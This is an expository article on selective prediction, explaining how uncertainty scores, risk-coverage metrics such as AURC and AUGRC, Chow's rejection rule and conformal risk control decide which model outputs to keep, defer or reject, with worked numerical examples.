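# Selective prediction: using uncertainty to decide which model outputs to keep, revise, defer or reject

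## What is selective prediction, and how is its success measured?

In selective prediction, a system keeps the outputs that are probably right and may withhold or redirect those whose estimated chance of error is too high. An ordinary classifier labels every input, including those on which it does little better than guess. Engineers first worked on the idea in the 1950s for machines that read characters, and researchers now apply it to medical images, chemical analysis and language models.

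### Predictor, score and gate

A selective prediction system has a predictor, which is any model that turns an input into an output, such as a network that assigns one of ten labels to a photograph. Each output comes with an uncertainty score, a number used to rank outputs from least to most likely to be wrong. Most papers instead use a confidence score, which reverses this ranking. The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability. The last layer of a typical classifier gives every class a positive number, these numbers sum to one, and the score is the largest of them. A gate then compares each output's confidence score with a threshold, passes the outputs that score high enough, and flags the others.

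Only the order of the scores matters for the gate, so a score has to rank answers well but need not be a true probability, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence for each of its right answers and 98% for each of its wrong ones. The model is very badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right, but a threshold of 98.5% still separates all the right answers from the wrong ones.

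Two numbers describe what the gate does. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system keeps the model's own output. Selective risk is the error rate among the outputs it keeps. In symbols, let $f(x)$ be the prediction for input $x$ and $y$ the true answer, let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and let $g(x)$ be 1 if the gate keeps the output and 0 if it flags it. Then

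$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

On a test set, coverage and selective risk are both calculated by counting. The denominator of selective risk is the number of outputs kept, so selective risk can fall because errors were removed from the kept set, or rise because correct answers were removed. Much of the later argument about metrics depends on this denominator.

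Depending on the application, a system can reject, defer or refine a flagged output. Rejection leaves the input without an answer. Deferral passes the input to another model or a person; *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) does this with the cervical-smear images on which its classifier is least confident. Refinement produces a new output or corrects part of the old one, which may make a wrong output right (recovery) or a right output wrong (harm). Coverage and selective risk fully describe the outcome of rejection but only part of the outcome of deferral or refinement, because the second model or the revision can repeat the errors even when a score identifies them perfectly.

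Errors also differ in their source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains even with full knowledge of how the data arise. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data or a better model could remove it. A newcomer to a town may not know whether the local pharmacy opens on Sundays, but can find out by checking the hours on its door. Total uncertainty, the expected loss of the prediction given what one knows, includes both kinds. The distinction matters mostly for deciding what to do with a flagged input, because a second opinion can help only when the uncertainty is epistemic. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between ambiguity rejection, where a system refuses an input because several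 labels fit it about equally well, and novelty rejection, where it refuses an input because it is unlike anything in the training data.

### From character readers to language models

Chi-Keung Chow published a design for an optimum character reader in 1957. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best possible rejection rule and derives a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. Chow assumes that the probabilities behind the data are fully known, but they never are for a model that learns from examples.

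Character recognition also produced an early case of researchers comparing whole curves. Participants at a conference submitted more than 115 sets of results, which NIST, the US standards institute, scored. Some included only a list of rejected characters, which gives a single point on the curve, with one rejection rate and one error rate. Most included a confidence value for every character, which let the organisers plot a system's error rate against its rejection rate at every threshold.

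The current vocabulary owes a lot to El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). They adopted the term "selective classification", defined coverage and risk for a learner that does not know the data distribution, and focused on the trade-off between the two. In their idealised setting, some rule in a given family labels every input correctly, but the learner does not know which one. The learner can guarantee zero risk by keeping an input only if all the rules that fit the training examples agree on it. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other zero-risk strategy has higher coverage. With a finite family of rules, the rejected share shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of training examples. This can fail with an infinite family, such as linear classifiers, for which some data distributions force the learner to reject everything. Because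 the setting has no noise, all of the uncertainty is epistemic, and it shows up as disagreement among the rules that fit the training examples.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to deep networks seven years later. They used the network's maximum softmax probability as the score and set the threshold on held-out data so that the true error rate would stay below a chosen target with probability 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network erred on about 6.5% of images. With a target of 1% error, it kept 79% of a separate test set and erred on 0.92% of the images it kept. On the much larger ImageNet, they could guarantee a 2% error rate at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same definitions of coverage and selective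 risk for text.

### Ten predictions

A small example can illustrate all the usual measures. Suppose a model makes ten predictions. Ordered from most to least confident, they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold admits them one at a time.

| Outputs kept | Newest output | Errors kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 |
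| 2 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 1 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 5 | right | 1 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | right | 1 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 7 | right | 1 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 8 | wrong | 2 | 2/8 = 0.250 |
| 9 | right | 2 | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | wrong | 3 | 3/10 = 0.300 |

At full coverage the model has an accuracy of 70%. At 60% coverage the selective risk is 1/6, and at 30% coverage it is zero. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk (the last column) against coverage. It stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 0.25 at 40%, and falls to 0.14 at 70%. It then jumps again, dips slightly, and ends at 0.30. A stricter gate therefore does not always lower the risk. Cutting coverage from 70% to 40% discards three right answers but keeps the confident error, so the selective risk rises from 0.14 to 0.25. With thousands of test cases these jumps mostly disappear, except at the lowest coverage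 levels, where the risk is still an average over a handful of outputs.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed a way to reduce the curve to one number, at a time when the field had no agreed measure for the quality of a confidence score. Their AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all thresholds:

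$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the selective risk with the $k$ most confident outputs kept. The ten values in the table average 0.153. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the number a concrete meaning: it estimates the selective risk to expect if somebody picks the target coverage uniformly at random. A score with no information leaves the expected error rate the same at every coverage, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses that flat line as its baseline. Here the flat line lies at 0.30, about twice what the model's score achieves.

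The area is lowest when all seven right predictions rank ahead of the three wrong ones, an ordering that can only be known in hindsight. The selective risk then stays at zero up to 70% coverage and rises to 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10 as the three errors are added. In general, a model of accuracy $a$ makes no errors up to coverage $a$ under the best ordering. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the selective accuracy at any higher coverage $c$ as $a/c$, so the selective risk is $1 - a/c$. Real scores do worse than this ordering, partly because some inputs are ambiguous for any model.

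The area under the best-ordering curve is 0.065 for the ten predictions. Subtracting it from the AURC gives an excess (E-AURC) of 0.088. Geifman and colleagues also derive an approximation to the best area for large test sets, $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the overall error rate. For $r = 0.3$ it gives 0.050, a poor match for the exact 0.065 on ten predictions. On their test of 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, the exact area was 0.04802 and the approximation 0.04800. The network's error rate was 29% at full coverage and about 6% at half coverage, while the best ordering would have produced no errors up to 71% coverage.

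AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven correct outputs and three wrong ones make 21 correct-wrong pairs. Three correct outputs rank above the most confident error, six above the second and seven above the third, so 16 of the 21 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. A random score gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1.

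Published values of these metrics are less comparable than the definitions suggest, because studies compute them differently. The Pap smear study computes AURC by joining the points of the curve with straight lines and dividing by the width of the coverage range. On the ten predictions, that method gives 0.154 for the actual order, which is almost unchanged, but 0.055 instead of 0.065 for the best order. The study also trained five classifiers on different parts of the data and rescaled the confidence of each separately. It notes that the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five AURCs, because pooling ranks confidence values from different scales against each other. Results can also depend on the order in which predictions with tied scores are listed. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, avoids this by averaging over random orders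 within each tie.

### Why the metrics disagree

A low AURC can come from a good ordering or from a model that rarely errs. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, give the example of an AURC of 0.05, which could come from an ideal score on a weak classifier or a random score on a classifier with a 5% error rate. The weak classifier would have an error rate of about 30%, according to the approximation for the best-ordering area. Mixing the two qualities may be acceptable when choosing which system to deploy, since fewer errors are welcome whatever the reason, but it is a serious confound when trying to find out which score detects errors best.

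E-AURC only partly achieves its aim of removing the model's accuracy from the comparison. On a large test set, a random score has an E-AURC of about 0.25 if the model errs 30% of the time and about 0.05 if it errs 5% of the time, although the score is equally useless in both cases. Cattelan and Silva therefore divide the E-AURC by the value that a random score would get on the same model. Their normalized AURC is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one, whatever the model's accuracy. For the ten predictions, it is 0.38.

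Accuracy is only one source of disagreement. Suppose the confidence score in the table is score A, and a different score B orders the same ten predictions as five right, then three wrong, then two right. The model and its errors are the same under both scores, and only the order of the predictions differs.

| Ordering | Selective risk at 50% coverage | Selective risk at 80% coverage | AURC | E-AURC | AUROC |
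|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.153 | 0.088 | 0.76 |
| Score B | 0 | 0.375 | 0.146 | 0.081 | 0.71 |
| Best ordering | 0 | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0 | 1 |
| Random ordering, on average | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.235 | 0.50 |

By AURC, score B is slightly better. By AUROC, score A is. The explanation lies in how much each error weighs. An error at rank $k$ enters the selective risk at every coverage from that rank on, and it does most damage where the system keeps few outputs. Its total contribution to AURC is

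$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Under score A, the error in fourth place contributes 0.110 of the AURC of 0.153, and the error in last place contributes 0.010. If the error in fourth place were in first place instead, the AURC would more than double, to 0.337, while the AUROC would fall from 0.76 to 0.62.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the same weights for an unlimited supply of data. AURC is then the error rate with each error multiplied by $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of outputs whose confidence is no higher. The weights average one, but they have no upper limit. An error in the middle of the ranking counts 0.7 times, and an error at the edge of the most confident 1% counts 4.6 times. The paper also shows that the usual estimate of AURC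 from a test set is generally biased, though it converges on the true value as the test set grows. AURC is therefore a poor way to settle close comparisons on small benchmarks, where one confident error more or less can change the result.

Heavy weights at the top of the ranking may be justified. A laboratory that plans to trust the model only on its surest cases has reason to prefer score B, because at 50% coverage none of the outputs it keeps are wrong, compared with one in five for score A. A service that wants to keep 80% of the outputs should choose score A. AUROC doesn't distinguish between these needs either, since it counts every misordered pair equally, wherever the pair sits in the ranking. An area or a pair count is useful for comparing methods without a particular use in mind, but someone who already knows the intended coverage should look at the selective risk there.

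The Brier score and the log-likelihood measure confidence by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes. Both reflect calibration as well as how well confidence ranks the outputs, so a model can improve on them without catching any more errors. Neither works with a confidence score that is not a probability. *ShiftGuard* therefore reports them separately from its selective metrics.

### Generalized risk

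In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) think the problem with AURC begins with selective risk, the quantity it averages. Selective risk is a conditional probability, the chance that an output is wrong given that the gate has kept it. A patient who receives a result from a system with a fixed threshold wants to know this. But when a researcher evaluates the system across all thresholds, nobody has yet decided which outputs to keep. Traub and colleagues therefore want a joint probability, the chance that an incoming case is both wrong and kept, an event they call a silent failure. Their generalized risk divides the number of errors kept by the number of all inputs, while selective risk divides it by the number of outputs kept.

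For the ten predictions under score A, the generalized risk at each threshold is the "errors kept" column divided by ten. It is 0 at the first three thresholds, 0.1 at the next four, 0.2 at the next two and 0.3 at the last. It never falls as coverage rises, so the curve has no sawtooth. The average over the ten thresholds is 0.11, which is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Like AURC, AUGRC gives more weight to confident errors than to unconfident ones, but its weights fall in equal steps down the ranking. An error in first place weighs ten times as much as one in last place, compared with 29 times in AURC.

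AUGRC also has a simple relation to accuracy $a$ and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

This makes it half the probability that, of two outputs drawn at random, either both are wrong or the more confident one is wrong and the other right. The second term is what remains under a perfect ordering; the first is the price of bad ordering. (The formula is for large test sets. On ten predictions it gives 0.095, a little under the 0.11 from direct averaging.)

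Traub and colleagues argue for the metric from five requirements. A metric for the whole system should (1) depend on both accuracy and ordering, (2) improve whenever one of them improves and the other stays the same, (3) judge the ordering by how many pairs are out of place, as AUROC does, (4) accept any confidence score, and (5) accept any measure of error. In their analysis, AURC fails the second and third requirements, and normalizing it, as Cattelan and Silva do, does not fix this, because for a given model the normalized version is just AURC shifted and rescaled.

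Traub and colleagues give a real example of this failure on CIFAR-10, where they compare two methods. One trains the network with an explicit option to abstain and uses that option as its score. The other runs the network several times with random units switched off and measures how spread out the averaged prediction is. The abstention method had higher accuracy and better ordering, but it got the worse AURC because of a few very confident errors, out of 446 in total. Among the images behind the two methods' most confident errors, Traub and colleagues found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. This is the strongest part of their case, because a good model will confidently contradict some of a dataset's labelling mistakes, and AURC gives those cases the most weight.

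The choice of metric also affects which methods rank highest. Across six datasets and 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the datasets. The rankings under each metric stayed stable when the test data were repeatedly resampled, so noise is an unlikely explanation. These results can't establish which ranking is right, because that depends on whether one accepts the five requirements, particularly the second and third. A user who will only operate at low coverage might reasonably reject them. Traub and colleagues themselves suggest using a partial area under the curve for applications where some range of coverage is irrelevant.

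*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a later paper on rare-disease diagnosis, points out a consequence of the formula. When two scores rank the outputs of the same model, accuracy is the same for both, so AUGRC decreases linearly as AUROC rises. The better score by one metric is then always the better score by the other, and AUGRC is not an independent check. For example, score A is better than score B by both AUGRC (0.11 against 0.12) and AUROC, although B is better by AURC. AUGRC adds information beyond AUROC only when accuracy differs, as it does between separate models or when a method changes the predictions along with the score.

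All of these areas, in their usual form, count every error equally. Suppose that under score A the error in fourth place is a misspelt drug name and the one in last place is a tenfold overdose. Swapping them would make the model confident about the overdose but leave every curve and area unchanged. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models whose errors differ in severity, proves this for AURC and E-AURC, and extends the result to any metric that depends only on the sequence of right and wrong outputs. It also shows that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order from a measure that accounts for severity. Generalized risk with a right-or-wrong loss also ignores severity. But the loss $\ell$ in both kinds of risk can take values other than 0 and 1, so anyone who can assign a number to the severity of each kind of error can include it in the loss before drawing the curve.

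## When should a prediction be rejected, and how is the threshold set?

Once we assign a penalty to each kind of error and to rejecting an input, a short calculation gives the best decision for every input. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after Chi-Keung Chow.

### Chow's rule

Let $\ell(y,\hat{y})$ be the cost of answering $\hat{y}$ when the truth is $y$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the cost of rejecting an input. Take a single input $x$, and suppose for now that the system knows the true probability $p(y\mid x)$ of every label. The expected loss of answering $\hat{y}$ is the cost of that answer averaged over the labels that might be true. The best answer is the one with the smallest expected loss, which is

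$$r^*(x) = \min_{\hat{y}} \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ell(y,\hat{y}).$$

Rejecting incurs a loss of $\varepsilon$ whatever the truth is, so answering has the lower expected loss when $r^*(x)$ is below $\varepsilon$, and rejecting does when $r^*(x)$ is above it. If the two are equal, either decision is optimal. The system's overall expected loss is the average over all inputs, and a decision about one input doesn't change the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input minimizes the overall loss.

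If every error has a loss of 1, the expected loss of the best answer is one minus the probability of the most likely label. If rejecting has a loss of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the system rejects whenever that probability is below 90%. With only two labels, the top probability is never below one half, so the system should always answer if the loss for rejecting is 0.5 or more.

The rejection rule changes when some errors are worse than others. Suppose that a screening program labels people "healthy" or "ill". The loss is 10 for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm, and 0.5 for sending the case to a doctor. If the probability of disease is $p$, the expected loss is $10p$ for "healthy" and $1-p$ for "ill".

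| Probability of disease | Expected loss of "healthy" | Expected loss of "ill" | Cheapest decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.98 | answer "healthy" |
| 7% | 0.70 | 0.93 | reject |
| 30% | 3.00 | 0.70 | reject |
| 60% | 6.00 | 0.40 | answer "ill" |

The program should reject its prediction for any patient whose probability of disease is between 5% and 50%. At 7%, it rejects the prediction even though "healthy" is 93% likely to be right, while at 60% it answers "ill" even though that answer is 40% likely to be wrong. A rule based on the top probability would instead reject the 60% case before the 7% case.

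In practice the network's own probabilities usually stand in for the true ones. Calibration then matters, although it doesn't matter for ranking. If a network reports 95% confidence for answers that are right only 85% of the time, a system with a rejection cost of 0.1 will keep them, at an expected loss of 0.15 each. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, add that the classical rule covers only aleatoric uncertainty, because it assumes full knowledge of how the data arise. For a model trained on limited data, they give a Bayesian version that averages the label probabilities over all the models the data leave possible, weighted by their plausibility. The rule keeps its form, but the quantity it compares with $\varepsilon$ is now the total uncertainty. (Their own proposal, which compares the cost with expected regret instead, belongs to the debate about epistemic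 uncertainty.)

### A price, a cap or a floor

It is often hard to say how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv mention an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where one would have to weigh a handover against a crash. Two methods avoid this comparison. One is to cap the selective risk and keep as many outputs as the cap allows. The other is to set a minimum coverage and make the selective risk as low as possible.

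Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that all three problems have the same kind of solution. The system chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss, keeps it if that loss is below a threshold, and rejects it if the loss is above. Only the threshold differs between the problems. To see why, suppose a system keeps some inputs with a 20% chance of error and rejects an equal share with a 10% chance. Swapping the two groups leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the selective risk, so the original system was not optimal for any of the three problems. The argument also applies to a trained classifier that doesn't always give the best answer, as long as the threshold is applied to the expected loss of the answer it actually gives.

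Suppose 60% of inputs are easy, with a 1% chance of error; 20% are medium, with a 10% chance; and 20% are hard, with a 30% chance.

| Formulation | Requirement | What the system keeps | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price on rejection | 0.2 per rejected input | easy and medium | 80% | 3.25% |
| Cap on risk | at most 5% | easy, medium and 28% of the hard | 85.6% | 5% |
| Floor on coverage | at least 90% | easy, medium and half of the hard | 90% | 6.2% |

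The second and third rows show why the best strategy may need a random decision at the boundary. All the hard inputs have the same expected loss, so no threshold can separate them. Keeping all of them would raise the selective risk to 8.6%, and keeping none would leave part of the allowed risk unused. The optimal system therefore keeps each hard input with a probability of 28%. Randomness is never necessary when rejection carries a penalty, because keeping and rejecting an input at the boundary have the same expected loss once the penalty is included. It is also unnecessary when the expected loss varies continuously, since exact ties have probability zero. Ties are common with coarse scores, such as the number of networks out of five that agree. Choosing at random which patients' predictions to keep may be hard to defend, and a hospital could instead reject the whole tied group and accept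 the lower coverage.

In the second row, the average loss is capped at 5%, yet the threshold is an expected loss of 30%, because the many easy inputs lower the average enough to allow some hard ones. A cap on the average is therefore much weaker than the same cap on every input.

These strategies can replace the expected loss with any score that ranks inputs in the same order. Franc, Prusa and Voracek call a score proper if, whenever one input has a lower expected loss than another, it also has a lower score. One minus the maximum softmax probability is proper if the network's probabilities are correct and all errors have the same loss. In the screening example, it is not proper even with perfect probabilities. One remedy is to train a second model to predict the classifier's loss from the input. Franc, Prusa and Voracek prove that, with unlimited data, the best such predictor is the expected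 loss.

### From a labelled sample to a threshold

Even with a proper score, the threshold still has to be chosen. The natural way is to run the model on a calibration set, made up of labelled cases not used in training, and loosen the threshold until the error rate among the kept outputs reaches the target. However, this error rate is only an estimate from a sample. If a threshold keeps 500 calibration outputs and 5 of them are wrong, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could well be higher.

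Geifman and El-Yaniv use an exact binomial upper bound. With $k$ errors among $n$ kept outputs, the bound is the error rate $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate is $b$. For 5 errors among 500 outputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the solution is about 2.1%, so the one-sided 95% bound is about twice the observed rate of 1%. At an error rate of 2.1%, 500 outputs would contain 10 or 11 errors on average, and only one such sample in twenty would have 5 or fewer. With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta$, which gives a bound of 0.99% for 300 outputs. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 outputs with no errors.

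These figures hold for a threshold chosen in advance. Trying many thresholds on the same data and picking the passing one that accepts the most predictions tends to select one that passed by chance. Suppose 20 thresholds all have a true risk above the target, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. In practice the tests share most of their data, so the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried.

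Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to limit the number of thresholds they test. They sort the calibration cases by confidence and first try the threshold that keeps the more confident half. If the upper bound on the error rate is below the target, the next threshold keeps more cases; otherwise, it keeps fewer. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes 13 steps for 5,000 calibration cases, and each bound uses $\delta/13$. For 300 outputs without an error, this correction raises the 95% bound from 1% to 1.8%. Correcting for all 5,000 possible thresholds would raise it to 3.8%.

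In all 38 settings the paper reports, across three image datasets, the error rate among the kept test images stayed below the target. But the published bounds are lower than the paper's formula gives. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the calibration half had about 5,000 images. The threshold kept 78% of them, with an error rate of 0.79%, or about 31 errors among 3,900. With $\delta = 0.001$, the binomial bound for those counts is about 1.3%, and dividing $\delta$ by 13 raises it to 1.5%. The paper lists 0.99%. If the true rate were 0.99%, a sample with so few errors would turn up about one time in eight, whereas the stated 99.9% confidence allows at most one in a thousand. The test results are good evidence that the threshold worked, but the calibration counts don't support that confidence. Supporting it would take a stricter threshold, which would keep fewer images.

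*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to search over thresholds without dividing $\delta$ among them. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true risk exceeds the target, and approves the threshold if that hypothesis is rejected. The tests run from the most promising threshold to the least, in an order that must be fixed without using the calibration data. Each test uses the full $\delta$, and testing stops the first time the hypothesis can't be rejected. The procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it first approves the earliest bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

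In selective prediction, the natural order for testing thresholds is from strict to loose, but the strictest thresholds keep very few outputs. With a 1% target error rate and 95% confidence, a threshold that keeps fewer than 299 calibration outputs fails even if none of them is wrong, and the search stops at the first failure. The search therefore has to start at a looser threshold, or from several thresholds that split $\delta$ between them.

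### Conformal risk control

The methods so far give a high-probability guarantee: for at least 95% of the calibration sets one might have drawn, say, the chosen threshold has a true risk below the target. A different family of methods controls the risk on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume a loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. They pick the least cautious setting for which

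$$\frac{(\text{total loss on the } n \text{ calibration cases}) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the target. The added 1 stands for the next case, counted as if it had the worst possible loss. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the rule allows a total loss of 9.

The proof needs one assumption about the data, exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy it. Under this assumption, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases, so its expected loss is at most the average that the rule limits. The proof needs no assumption about the model, and a bad model only makes the system more cautious. But the proof no longer applies if the new cases come from another hospital or a later year.

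*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this average is taken over both the calibration data and the new case. One of the original experiments, on outlining polyps in images of the gut, shows how this differs from a high-probability guarantee. The loss was the share of polyp pixels missed, the target was 10%, and each run used 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many single splits must therefore have ended above 10%, though some of the spread comes from the limited number of test images. A guarantee on the average is enough for a team that recalibrates every week, but a team that calibrates once and then runs the system for years depends on a single calibration set and probably wants the high-probability version.

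Setting a threshold also requires choosing which risk to limit. One option is the fraction of all inputs whose output is wrong but kept. Traub and colleagues count these silent failures in their generalized risk. A stricter gate can't increase this fraction, so conformal risk control applies directly. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) recommends this kind of limit when total harm has to stay within a fixed amount. But the limit can be met even when many of the kept outputs are wrong. A limit of 1% allows an average of 10 kept errors per 1,000 inputs, so a system that keeps only 20 of those outputs could get half of them wrong. If each kept output has to be trustworthy, the limit should be on the selective risk, which is the error rate among kept outputs.

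Selective risk is harder to control because its denominator moves with the threshold. The standard trick is to multiply it out. Selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

$$E\big[\text{kept}\times(\text{wrong}-\alpha)\big]\le 0,$$

where "kept" and "wrong" are 1 or 0. Every wrong answer kept then adds $1-\alpha$, and every right answer kept takes away $\alpha$. At a 10% target, nine right answers pay for one wrong one. But Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, explain why this new loss breaks the earlier proof: a stricter gate lowers the loss when it rejects a wrong answer and raises it when it rejects a right one. This is the sawtooth of the risk-coverage curve again. The 2022 paper had already shown that for losses which can rise as well as fall, its rule can miss the target by almost any amount.

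Several repairs exist, and their guarantees differ in strength. Lin and Dong require the inequality to hold on the calibration data, with a small margin, at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it does not bound the error for a calibration set of any particular size. With a target of 15% error on conversational questions, two language models erred on an average of 14.3% of the answers they kept. They kept 46% of all answers, about 6 percentage points more than a high-probability bound allowed. In other researchers' tests on language models, error rates sometimes exceed such targets.

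Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, measures how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. If it hardly moves, the simple rule misses its target by little, and tightening the target by that amount restores the guarantee. He tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among the kept outputs. The correction was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just below 90% with the simple rule and just above 90% with the corrected one, while *Learn then Test* was much more cautious and varied more between runs. He estimates the size of the correction from resampled data and leaves a proof that the estimate is reliable to future work. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead directly bounds how far the risk can exceed its target. This bound grows only with the logarithm of the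 number of thresholds tried and shrinks as the calibration set grows.

Bai and Jin obtain a finite-sample guarantee in another way. For each new input, they use the calibration data to calculate a non-negative number $e$, built so that its product with the unknown loss $L$ averages at most 1. If the system keeps an input only when $e \ge 1/\alpha$, then $\alpha e \ge 1$ for every kept input, so the loss from kept inputs, averaged over all inputs, is at most $\alpha E[L\,e] \le \alpha$. This controls the fixed budget. To control the average loss per kept output, they apply a multiple-testing procedure to a whole batch of inputs. Both versions need only exchangeability, and both accept graded losses, such as the money wasted on an inactive drug candidate. The second version counts a batch with no kept outputs as zero loss, so a system that keeps nothing in nine batches out of ten and gets half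 its outputs wrong in the tenth would average 5%.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) presents a method that first sets a confidence threshold to keep a required share of inputs, then gives each kept input a list of labels long enough to hold the risk at its target. If the threshold is set from the calibration cases alone, the new case is treated differently from them, and the cases that pass the threshold are no longer exchangeable. One version of the method therefore includes the new input when it sets the threshold. This preserves the exact average guarantee, but the system has to recalculate the threshold for every input. The other version sets the threshold once and allows for uncertainty in the share of inputs kept, which gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability.

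The two versions performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of retinas graded for diabetic damage. With a required coverage of 70% and a risk target of 10%, the fixed-threshold version had a risk of about 9.6% on CIFAR-10. This risk is the chance that the right label is missing from a list that averaged about 2.5 labels, which is a weaker standard than a single correct answer.

### What the guarantee means for one input

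All of these guarantees concern averages over many inputs, or over many calibration sets and inputs together. A patient's result may therefore have more than a 5% chance of being wrong even if it passed a gate with a 5% cap. In the worked case above, the system kept some inputs with a 30% chance of error and still met its cap exactly. A guarantee for all inputs together also doesn't guarantee the same error rate within a subgroup. If 90% of the kept outputs come from a common group with a 3% error rate and 10% from a rare one with a 20% error rate, the overall error rate is 4.7%, which still meets a 5% cap.

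Setting a penalty for rejection comes closer to protecting the individual. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.05 for a rejection, Chow's rule rejects every output whose own chance of error is above 5%. But this depends on the probabilities being right for that input. A calibration set rarely contains an exact copy of the input, so the labelled data can check the probabilities only for groups of similar cases.

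## Which scores are best at finding a model's errors?

The simplest confidence score, the maximum softmax probability, is hard to improve on. In the studies below, averaging several separately trained networks gives the clearest improvement, but it multiplies the computation needed. Most other additions bring small gains or none.

### Scores from one network

The last layer of a classifier first computes one number per class, called a logit. With logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

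$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability is the largest $p_j$. Two other scores use the same probabilities and also take almost no computation. Entropy, $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, is an uncertainty score, low when one class has nearly all the probability. The margin is the difference between the two largest probabilities.

Top probability, entropy and margin all rank outputs in the same order when there are two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of image A, with class probabilities of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01), and image B, with (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). Image A has the higher top probability and the lower entropy (0.72 against 1.00), so a gate that uses either of these scores keeps A before B. A gate that uses the margin keeps B before A, because B's margin is 0.32 and A's is 0.21. The choice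 of score doesn't change the predicted class for either image.

### Scores from several predictions

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random set of a network's units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network many times, and uses the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty score. This needs no extra training, but every prediction takes many runs.

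A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 90% for each of two photographs. Four others give "cat" 88%, 92%, 90% and 90% for the first photograph, but 30%, 55%, 25% and 40% for the second. The averages are 90% and 48%, so the ensemble separates two photographs that the first network scored the same.

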